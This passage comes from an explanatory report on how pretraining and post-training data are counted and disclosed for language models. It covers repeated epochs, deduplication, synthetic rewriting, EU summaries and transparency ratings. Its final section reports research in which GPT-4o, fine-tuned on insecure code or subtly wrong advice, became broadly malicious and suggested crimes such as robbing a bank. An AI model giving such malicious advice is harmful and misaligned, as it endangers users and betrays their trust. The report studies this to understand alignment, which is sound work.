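The middle figure also affects how to interpret experiments on base models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 to see how much information each needed to perform a task well. If a pretrained version has already learned from instruction data, such a comparison counts some of that data's effect as an effect of pretraining.

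## How do repeated passes and rewritten text change the counts?

Repeated passes usually make the quoted ratio of pretraining to post-training data too high. A developer's figure of 10 trillion pretraining tokens normally counts every pass, so it overstates how much different text the model has seen. A figure of a million SFT examples normally counts each example once, even if the model trained on it several times. Rewritten text can also mislead, because it makes a pretraining corpus look more varied than its sources.

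Suppose a developer makes 2.5 passes over a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, then four passes over a million SFT examples that average 1,000 tokens each.

| Counting rule | Pretraining tokens | SFT tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As usually quoted: passes count in pretraining but not in SFT | 10 trillion | 1 billion | 10,000:1 |
| Unique tokens on both sides | 4 trillion | 1 billion | 4,000:1 |
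| Tokens trained on, on both sides | 10 trillion | 4 billion | 2,500:1 |

The quoted ratio counts repeated passes for pretraining but not for SFT. It is 2.5 times the ratio of unique tokens, because pretraining made 2.5 passes over its data, and four times the ratio of tokens trained on, because SFT made four passes.

InstructGPT's ratio of pretraining to SFT data depends on how passes are counted. The 52,000:1 figure includes GPT-3's repeated passes but only one pass over the SFT data. Counting one pass on each side gives about 41,000:1, and counting every pass on both sides gives 26,000:1.

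### How often developers repeat data

OpenAI chose to repeat some of GPT-3's sources, even though Common Crawl alone had enough text to train the largest model without using any sequence twice, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The three repeated sources (WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia) held only 7% of the collection's tokens but supplied about 30% of the text GPT-3 trained on. OpenAI accepted a little overfitting in exchange for higher-quality text, which meant the model might learn the repeated text too closely and predict new text slightly less well.

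Strict filtering is another reason to repeat data. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) notes that heavily filtered web datasets keep only a few trillion tokens, which may be too few to train a leading model without several passes.

In SFT, repetition is common but developers seldom explain how much they use. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, collected examples from published reports:

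- Olmo 3: two epochs
- DeepSeek-R1: two to three
- Llama 3: "multiple"
- s1, a research model trained on long reasoning examples: five
- LIMO, a research model trained on a small curated set of reasoning examples: 15

Counting repeated passes can considerably change the ratio of pretraining to post-training data. The estimate of 740:1 for Llama 3.1 assumes one pass over the SFT data, so two passes would lower it to about 370:1. In RL, developers reuse prompts, but the model generates new answers each time. R1-Zero, for example, generated 16 answers each time a question appeared in training.

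For the later stages of training, few developers publish both the number of unique tokens and the number of tokens trained on. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports both. The team assembled 1.17 trillion unique tokens for mid-training and post-training together. The largest model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in mid-training and 330 billion in SFT, or 2.23 trillion in all. On average, it made at most about 1.9 passes over the unique tokens, and probably fewer, because the team also mixed in pretraining text.

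That model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its ratio of pretraining and mid-training tokens to SFT tokens is unusually low, at about 52:1, compared with 134:1 for Olmo 3 7B Think. This assumes that the 330 billion SFT tokens include prompts and repeated passes.

### What is a repeated pretraining token worth?

For a few passes, a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass over 178 billion tokens.

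They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

$$D' = U + U\,r^{*}\left(1 - e^{-r/r^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $r$ is the number of passes after the first, and $r^{*}$ is a constant that they estimated at about 15. For a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens trained on | Effective tokens |
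|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion |

Under the formula, the effective total never exceeds 1,600 billion, however many passes the model makes. It also never falls, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw loss rise in some of their runs with many epochs. They left this out of the formula because they expected that precautions against overfitting could prevent it.

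Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat the harm as a separate cost. In their simplest version, repeated tokens count in full as training data, but the predicted loss also includes a penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = P \cdot r \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant estimated from the experiments. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with model size, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows. The formula with this penalty fits the 2023 experiments better than the original formula does.

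Lovelace and colleagues compared the training plans that the two approaches produce, using 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation for each. The 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, while a more detailed version of the new one gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.73 against 19.34 (lower is better).

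The penalty also depends on the training settings. Lovelace and colleagues cut it by about 70% with ten times the standard weight decay, a setting that discourages overfitting by keeping parameters small. No single value for a repeated token would therefore correct every published total.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text more directly by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each run that repeated data. For example, if two passes over 10 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 19 billion, each token in the second pass is worth 0.9 of a fresh token on average. Their main experiments used models with 23 million to 361 million parameters.

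A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh data. After that, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four to five epochs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten with 300. In the 2023 formula, this happens at about 25 epochs, so the new results support its high estimates for the first few passes but not for later ones.

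Chai and Xiong could compare some repeated runs with a single pass over the same text. About a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass, so they would have done better to stop early.

They also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. When every model had the same unique text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number barely changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size.

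Results depend on the order of the repeats as well as their number. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next gave worse results than spreading the repeats out, even though the token counts were the same.

These corrections change the ratio only modestly. Under the 2023 formula, four passes lower the effective pretraining total by 7%. If a model made five passes and the repeats were worth only half as much as fresh text, the total would fall by 40%. By comparison, counting the late stages as post-training instead of pretraining can change the ratio by a factor of more than 100. The experiments are far smaller than leading models' training runs, so the exact discount at the larger scale is uncertain.

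### Repetition can help more in SFT

In SFT on long reasoning examples, repeating a small dataset can work better than using a larger one once. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on samples of its own SFT data. In their longest runs, which made 51,200 updates on one example each, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on two mathematics tests and a science test.

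Part of the gain from repeated passes came from the model learning to finish its answers. After a single pass over 51,200 examples, the model finished its answer in 24% of attempts, compared with 89% for models trained for 32 epochs. An unfinished solution gets no marks, so the scores exaggerate the difference in reasoning ability. Improvement levelled off once the model could predict almost every token of its training examples, which suggests it had memorised them. The Olmo model's scores on new problems did not fall, although one might expect overfitting to lower them.

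The two runs trained on about the same number of tokens, 256 million each assuming 5,000 tokens per example. The ratio of Olmo 3's 6.08 trillion pretraining tokens to either run's total is about 24,000 to 1. Counting only unique tokens raises the ratio to about 3 million to 1 for the run with 400 examples, which makes the model that changed more appear to have had far less post-training.

The experiment shows that a discount for repeated tokens in pretraining can't simply be applied to SFT. Developers could avoid the problem by publishing unique tokens and the number of passes separately for each stage. The experiment doesn't show that Ettinger and colleagues should have used a smaller dataset for Olmo 3, because even the experiment's largest sample was only about 2% of the full SFT dataset.

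### Deduplication removes accidental repeats

The same web page can appear in several datasets, so one pass over a corpus may train the model on the same text many times. Deduplication finds copies across the corpus and normally keeps one, so the accuracy of a unique-token count depends on how well it finds them.

In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) reports that the Marin project's pipeline started with 152 datasets containing 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, counted with Llama 3's tokenizer. Deduplication removed 2.33 billion documents (12%) and 2.13 trillion tokens (8%). Another step removed 13.66 billion tokens from documents that overlapped with benchmark questions, leaving about 23.1 trillion tokens.

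Without these steps, Marin could have reported 9% more "unique" tokens and a correspondingly higher ratio, even though most of the extra text would have been copies. The difference between two developers' counts could be larger or smaller, depending on their sources and on how similar two texts must be for each developer to count them as copies.

After removing accidental repeats, Marin repeats some documents on purpose. Held argues that documents demonstrating important knowledge or skills can be "worth repeating many times", while lower-quality text is still useful because models will encounter plenty of it. The pipeline sorts documents into 200 groups by topic (40) and quality level (five). The team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and used the results to estimate how often to sample from each group.

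The size of the cleaned corpus therefore does not show how much of it a model was trained on. A 10-trillion-token run could make several passes over the best groups and leave more than half of the 23.1 trillion tokens unused.

### Rewriting creates new tokens from old text

Developers can also get more tokens from the same sources by having a model rewrite them. Each rewritten version counts as additional unique tokens because its wording is new, even if it contains no new facts. Rewriting therefore makes the number of unique tokens a less reliable measure of a corpus's variety.

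Moonshot AI compared rewriting text with repeating it for its Kimi K2 model, which it pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes using another model to rewrite long documents in short sections, with the preceding text included to keep each document coherent. Moonshot prompted that model for different styles and perspectives, then compared the meaning of each new version with the original.

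Moonshot continued training an early version of Kimi K2 in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The scores in the table are Moonshot's, while the token counts assume an original text of 1 billion tokens and rewritten versions of the same length.

| Training text | Unique tokens | Tokens trained on | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ten passes | 1 billion | 10 billion | 23.76 |
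| One rewritten version, ten passes | 1 billion | 10 billion | 27.39 |
| Ten rewritten versions, one pass each | 10 billion | 10 billion | 28.94 |

Ten different versions gave the best score, but a single rewritten version, repeated ten times, produced about 70% of the improvement over the original. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clearer or more useful wording, and less of it from variety. Moonshot did not test ten times as much fresh text, so the comparison can't show whether a rewritten token is as useful as a new one. For the final model's corpus, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice.

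NVIDIA used rewriting on a much larger scale. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, it applied five prompts to medium-high-quality web pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA presents this as a way to expand its stock of "unique high-quality tokens". The tokens are unique in the sense that they are worded differently, but the underlying pages were not new.

Other developers can then count the same rewritten text in their own corpora. The *K2-Horizon* team included NVIDIA's rewritten pages among its available pretraining data and generated much more itself. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the corpus for four of its models are synthetic. Some came from several rounds of processing:

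1. The team started with about 250 million mathematics problems.
2. One model wrote solutions with reasoning, for a total of 800 billion tokens.
3. Another model turned those solutions into study guides, adding 566 billion tokens.
4. It also turned them into dialogues, such as debates and interviews, adding 1.5 trillion.

The last two steps added about 2.6 tokens for every token of the original solutions, but no new problems. In a separate project, the team used about 6 million questions to generate 1.1 billion documents, totalling 3.18 trillion tokens. For each question, a model received relevant pages from the existing corpus and wrote texts in different forms, such as a lesson plan or a legal memorandum.

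Rewritten text can still be useful, because a worked explanation may teach a model something that is only implicit in the original page. The *K2-Horizon* team also added questions with answers calculated directly from a page, such as how many times a letter occurs. These contain no outside information, but they give the model practice in extracting information from the page.

To allow comparisons between models, developers would need to publish the sizes of both the original sources and the text generated from them. Without its 10 trillion synthetic tokens, the *K2-Horizon* corpus would shrink from 22 trillion tokens to 12 trillion, and its ratio to any post-training dataset would fall by about 45%. The smaller count would understate the amount of useful training data, but it gives a better idea of how much of the text was not synthetic.

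The team also checked the variety of its synthetic text by compressing it, since repetitive text compresses into less space. An early version of the data was much more repetitive than ordinary web pages. After the team added retrieved documents and more varied instructions, the data came close to natural text on this measure. But compression mainly detects repeated wording, so ten differently worded paraphrases of one article could appear varied even though they contain only that article's facts.

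## What do developers not disclose?

Many leading developers don't publish the size of their post-training data, and some no longer publish an exact size for their pretraining data either. These developers include OpenAI and Meta, the companies behind the earliest ratios above. OpenAI published average lengths for InstructGPT's prompts and demonstrations in 2022, and Meta did the same for Llama 3.1's examples in 2024. But for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Spark, the summaries that EU law requires give only a minimum size for all training text combined.

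| What the developer has published | Examples | What a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes for pretraining and SFT | Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, A.X K2, K2-Horizon | A ratio of pretraining to SFT tokens |
| A size for pretraining only | DeepSeek-V4 | A ratio that depends on an assumed post-training size |
| One range for all training text | GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | No useful ratio |

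Even the first group leaves gaps: NVIDIA, for example, gives no total for Ultra's main RL run.

### DeepSeek-V4: half of the ratio

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger model, Pro, was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one, Flash, on 32 trillion. Pro's total is the largest of any model discussed here, about a third more than Nemotron 3 Super's 25 trillion. The paper explains the post-training method at length but gives no totals for SFT examples, RL prompts, rollouts or tokens.

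More than ten specialist models served as teachers in V4's on-policy distillation. DeepSeek trained them for different fields and to reason at different lengths.

The possible ratios for Pro vary widely. The estimates below use SFT sizes from other models and include the teachers' training data.

| Assumption about SFT data | SFT tokens | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As much in total as DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 billion | about 7,700:1 |
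| Ten specialists, each with as much as DeepSeek-R1 | 43 billion | about 770:1 |
| Ten specialists, each with as much as NVIDIA's reasoning teacher | 400 billion | about 83:1 |

None of these is a good estimate of what DeepSeek did, but they show that knowing the pretraining total to within a trillion tokens doesn't help much when the post-training total could vary by a factor of 90. DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 and R1-Zero. It published R1's SFT token count and enough of R1-Zero's settings to calculate the number of rollouts.

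The V4 paper also doesn't give the size of mid-training, including the amount of agent data DeepSeek added at that stage. Readers therefore can't recalculate the ratio of pretraining to post-training data with mid-training moved to the other side.

In the paper, DeepSeek reports good results with only a "minimal set" of human annotations. The phrase refers to the reward model for tasks without a checkable answer, though it could easily be read as describing the whole post-training dataset. Conventional reward models need many human comparisons. DeepSeek instead had the language model judge responses against written criteria, and used RL to improve its judging. That reduces the need for human labels in one part of the process, but it has no bearing on how many SFT examples or rollouts DeepSeek used.

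Even published token totals would be hard to compare, because a rollout token stands for different amounts of feedback in DeepSeek's V4 and NVIDIA's Ultra. V4's student model learned from its teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens at each position in a rollout. DeepSeek chose this because scoring only the token the student had picked gave a noisy signal and often made training unstable. NVIDIA saw no benefit from more detailed scores when it trained Ultra.

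### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using the form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

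The summary has to cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. For text, the developer ticks a box for less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

The European Commission made the size ranges broad on purpose, to protect trade secrets. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom, so it includes both GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3 7B's 6 trillion. The developer gives one range for all sources together and doesn't have to reveal the mixture.

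The size refers to the data after processing and before training, which is closer to the number of unique tokens than to the number trained on. Developers may also leave out "dynamic datasets", which could be read to include the rollouts a model generates during training, so two developers might reasonably report different totals for the same kind of run.

The rules for naming datasets also cover pretraining data better than post-training data. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Ultra's entire SFT run used less than a quarter of that.

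California has its own law, AB 2013, enacted in 2024 with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI have to post a summary of their datasets, including the number of "data points", which they may give as general ranges. The law counts fine-tuning as training but doesn't require separate figures for each stage, and a data point need not be a token. If a developer counted a web page and a preference comparison as one data point each, readers couldn't use its total to calculate the ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens.

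### Can the EU summaries give a ratio?

The summaries for the best-known closed models can't be used to compare the sizes of pretraining and post-training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens". If the true total were 20 trillion, OpenAI would select that same category whether the ratio of pretraining to post-training data were 20,000:1, with about 1 billion post-training tokens, or 20:1, with about 950 billion.

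Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same range. It lists prompts and preference data from RL as part of the training corpus, alongside code, prose and synthetic text. Anthropic's only figure therefore combines pretraining and post-training data. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an online dataset compiled from the summaries, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark are also in the top range, and Microsoft's Phi-4 models are in the middle range.

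OpenAI also applies the quantities it states for GPT-6 Astra to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. The European Commission requires developers to update a model's summary when new training data makes a material difference. But a model already in the top size range stays there however much data the developer adds, so further post-training would never change its reported size.

Even an exact total can leave the size of the post-training data unknown. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) goes beyond the requirement and gives 17 trillion text tokens for Apertus 1.5, but that single total covers two base models and two post-trained versions. The institute plans to release the code that prepared its post-training data, which should eventually let outsiders count those tokens directly.

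Separate summaries for a base model and its post-trained version are more promising. If the base model is already on the EU market, the later summary may cover only the added data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by an AI accountability research group in Dublin, lists such pairs for two publicly backed models, France's Luciole and Poland's PLLuM. If both summaries gave only ranges, however, these are the limits a reader could calculate:

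| Range for the base model | Range for the added data | Possible token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 trillion | Less than 1 billion | More than 10,000:1 |
| More than 10 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | More than 1:1 |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion | Less than 1 billion | More than 1:1 |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Between 1:10,000 and 10,000:1 |

Only the first row is informative. Qwen2.5 would fall into it if only its SFT data were counted, with 18 trillion pretraining tokens and an estimated 0.85 billion SFT tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a ratio of about 285:1, but the ranges would show only that the ratio was above 1:1. For Olmo 3 7B Think, they would not show which dataset was larger. The ranges become less useful for comparing the two sizes as post-training datasets pass 1 billion tokens.

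The template lets developers add their own approximate data size. Giving a separate size for each of pretraining, mid-training and post-training would be enough to compare the stages.

### Leaks and estimates

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the details of how the company built its dataset and trained the model. The most widely repeated leaked figure for GPT-4's data comes from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. In July 2023 it reported about 13 trillion pretraining tokens, counting two passes over text and four over code, plus millions of rows of instruction data. OpenAI has not confirmed these numbers.

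If the report is right, GPT-4 had at most about 6.5 trillion unique pretraining tokens. The report describes the post-training data only as "millions of rows", which is too vague for more than a rough ratio. At Llama 3.1's average of 846 tokens per example, 1 million rows would give a ratio of about 15,000:1, and 10 million would give about 1,500:1. These ratios count repeated passes over the pretraining data but not over the post-training data. Both ratios are plausible for the period, so the leak adds little to what the published models of 2023 and 2024 already show. The tables above do not include this estimate.

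### How much do transparency ratings tell us?

The main ratings show that developers disclose little about training data, but none measures what is needed to calculate the ratio of pretraining to post-training data. The best-known rating is an annual index of 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

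The index has a single indicator for data size, defined as the size of the data used to build the model. Another covers whether the company discloses all its training stages, but not how much data each stage used. A company could therefore earn both points without giving separate totals for pretraining and post-training.

The fall in the average also overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the index in 2025. Fifty-five of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. The drop in participation is better evidence of a change in attitude. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

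NVIDIA was one of those that declined, and the index excludes non-profit developers such as Ai2, so it lacks the two developers that supply the most detailed ratios for 2025 and 2026.

AIAL's tracker is more current. AIAL counted 80 published EU summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none that it could find. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, and *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method.

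| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 (one summary) | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The grades do not indicate whether a ratio is available. Apertus 1.5 has the highest grade for usefulness, but its summary gives only one total for all training stages. The lowest grades in the table are for DeepSeek-V4, even though its technical paper gives an exact pretraining figure. The tracker assesses the summaries against the aims of the law, which include helping copyright holders find out whether developers used their work. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, for example, criticizes Anthropic for describing its data only in general terms and naming no dataset except Common Crawl.

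Developers who let anyone download a model's weights don't always release its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The sample doesn't represent every open project. In the report's introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss consortium for releasing its weights, data and training code.

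The 2025 index found a similar split. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, averaged 81 points. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues describe as among the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

### Are the known ratios typical?

The known ratios for 2025 and 2026 probably aren't typical of the strongest models. Mozilla reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four open. Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for any of the top four. Even among developers of open models, those that document their data most fully are mostly not the most influential.

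One reason to expect higher ratios of pretraining to SFT data from leading developers is that they pretrain on more tokens. If Olmo 3 7B Think had been pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was, and had used the same SFT data, its ratio would have been about 730:1 instead of 134:1.

However, OpenAI and Anthropic have sources of data that few open developers can match, which suggests that they do more post-training. OpenAI trains on some of its users' interactions and works with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Anthropic uses some customers' chats and coding sessions, and may use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. Neither company discloses how much of this data it uses or at which stage of training, so these sources don't prove that they do more post-training.

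The number of SFT tokens also depends on where the reasoning data comes from. Ai2 could fill Olmo 3's SFT dataset with long reasoning traces from existing models, but a company with the strongest model has no better one to take traces from. It may rely more on RL, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Such a company could do far more post-training than Ai2 and still report fewer SFT tokens.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the counting rule. If only SFT tokens count, the leaders' ratios could be higher or lower than the known ones. If rollouts count, the known ratios are probably too high for the leaders, because pretraining data has less room to grow than rollouts do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is only 1.65 times the size of Ultra's, and Wan and colleagues note that developers are close to using up public data. The model generates the rollouts itself, so the supply of public data doesn't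 limit them.

A leading model would not need an extraordinary amount of post-training for its ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens to fall below the known ratios. If it were pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, about 116 billion post-training tokens would match Ultra's ratio of 285:1. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on 330 billion tokens in SFT alone, and R1-Zero generated roughly 35 billion in a single RL run.

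This also affects the trend, because the series starts with companies that were among the leaders at the time and ends with Ai2 and NVIDIA. If today's leaders have lower ratios than those two, the fall from 26,000:1 for InstructGPT to 285:1 for Ultra understates the fall among leading developers. If only SFT tokens are counted, the series could just as well overstate that fall. Comparing NVIDIA's own models with each other avoids the change of developer, but NVIDIA's choices are weak evidence about how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their training data.

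## Does a small share of the training data mean a limited effect on behaviour?

A small share of the training data can have a large effect on behaviour. In one experiment, 6,000 examples of insecure code made OpenAI's GPT-4o give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other small datasets change behaviour only in situations much like their examples, and the token ratio doesn't predict how broad a dataset's effect will be.

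### Volume and coverage

The argument for a limited effect has three steps:

1. Pretraining text covers far more situations than post-training data does.
2. Training shapes behaviour mainly in situations similar to the training data.
3. Models get most of their knowledge from pretraining but most of their values, such as honesty, from post-training. A model's values should therefore hold in fewer situations than its knowledge does.

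Suppose a model learned bookkeeping in pretraining and learned honesty from short chats in post-training. If the argument is right, the model would run a company's accounts competently but might not be reliably honest while doing so.

The first step is almost certainly true, since no known post-training dataset is nearly as varied as a large web crawl. But the token ratio is weak evidence for it, because the ratio compares volumes of data, and the argument depends on coverage, the range of situations in the data. For example, the many repeated mathematics problems in Olmo 3's Think dataset add volume but little coverage.

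The amount of data may matter more for how long a behaviour lasts under further training, which is the subject of Ji and colleagues' theorem. A behaviour that is easy to remove could still appear in every kind of situation until it is removed.

The second step is the most doubtful, and developers depend on it being at least partly false. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) points out that post-training can't demonstrate every behaviour a developer wants in every situation, so the model has to generalise. But some evidence supports the step. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning corrected a model's bad behaviour in chat-like contexts but not beyond them.

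The third step is also a simplification. Pretraining text is full of moral judgments and stories about how AI systems behave, so a model may pick up values from it too.

### What a thousand examples can do

An early result was evidence against the second step. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 prompts and responses, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. The prompts were diverse, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The resulting model followed instructions well, even though 1,000 prompts can cover only a small fraction of what users ask.

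The paper's explanation became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) only teaches it which format to use with users. On this view, a small amount of post-training data can affect behaviour widely because post-training selects among things the model can already do.

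The hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced both with a quantity they call task complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $P$ a program. $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length of the shortest program that can also use a model with weights $\theta$. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. If it could call a language model, it might only need to contain a good prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many difficult tasks, access to a pretrained model makes the shortest program very short.

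No method can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in several ways and measured their lengths. Each measurement is an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained a small set of extra weights, and others contained compressed training examples, which the program unpacked and used to fine-tune the model. The researchers counted the script and everything stored in it, but left out standard Python libraries and the work of finding the program.

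Short programs greatly improved the models' scores. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For translation from English to French, a program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo 3 7B's score on a standard measure from 22.6 to 34.4.

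Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes for mathematics and 3.1 megabytes for following instructions. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped either model. SmolLM3's drop from gigabytes to kilobytes was the most extreme, but even Olmo 3's mathematics program shrank about 500-fold.

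Part of that fall may have occurred simply because the post-training data of both models included training examples for these two benchmarks. All the main tasks also have a definite target, such as a correct answer or a sentence in French, and none of them tests whether a model stays honest in an unfamiliar job.

Even so, the 545-byte program changed how Olmo 3 32B answered a whole class of questions. A change that contains little information can therefore have a broad effect, so the small size of a post-training dataset is a poor reason to expect a small effect.

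### Is it only bringing out what was there?

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis argue that post-training also teaches skills. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The model did much better on each task when trained on examples of that task than when trained on LIMA's. On many tasks, performance also kept rising with more fine-tuning data. If the model already had the skill and lacked only the format, a few examples should be enough.

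Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the target score. In their own results, raising the score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even their largest programs could not improve much on 78.4%. They accept that reaching a model's full potential may take considerably more information. This narrows the disagreement. The first large gain takes little information and later gains take much more, but neither side has shown whether giving a model good values is more like the first gain or the later ones.

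Chess allows a cleaner test because researchers can control all of a model's training data and check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, then used RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right.

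On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it reinforced some wrong moves too. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it did little to raise the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, and sometimes slightly lowered it. In this setting, post-training mostly made existing abilities reliable, with some real discovery on hard puzzles.

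The chess models also improved faster under RL if they had pretrained on more tokens. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern across checkpoints pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. With the same RL, more pretraining means a higher ratio of pretraining to post-training tokens, so these results count against treating a high ratio as a sign of weak post-training. However, the experiments measured skill, and the pattern may be different for values.

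### Narrow training, broad effects

The strongest evidence against the second step comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. This made the model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The dataset had about half as many examples as InstructGPT's demonstration dataset.

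Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested how general the effect was in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, and tested each copy on 44 questions designed to reveal bad intentions. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. When a user asked a copy fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

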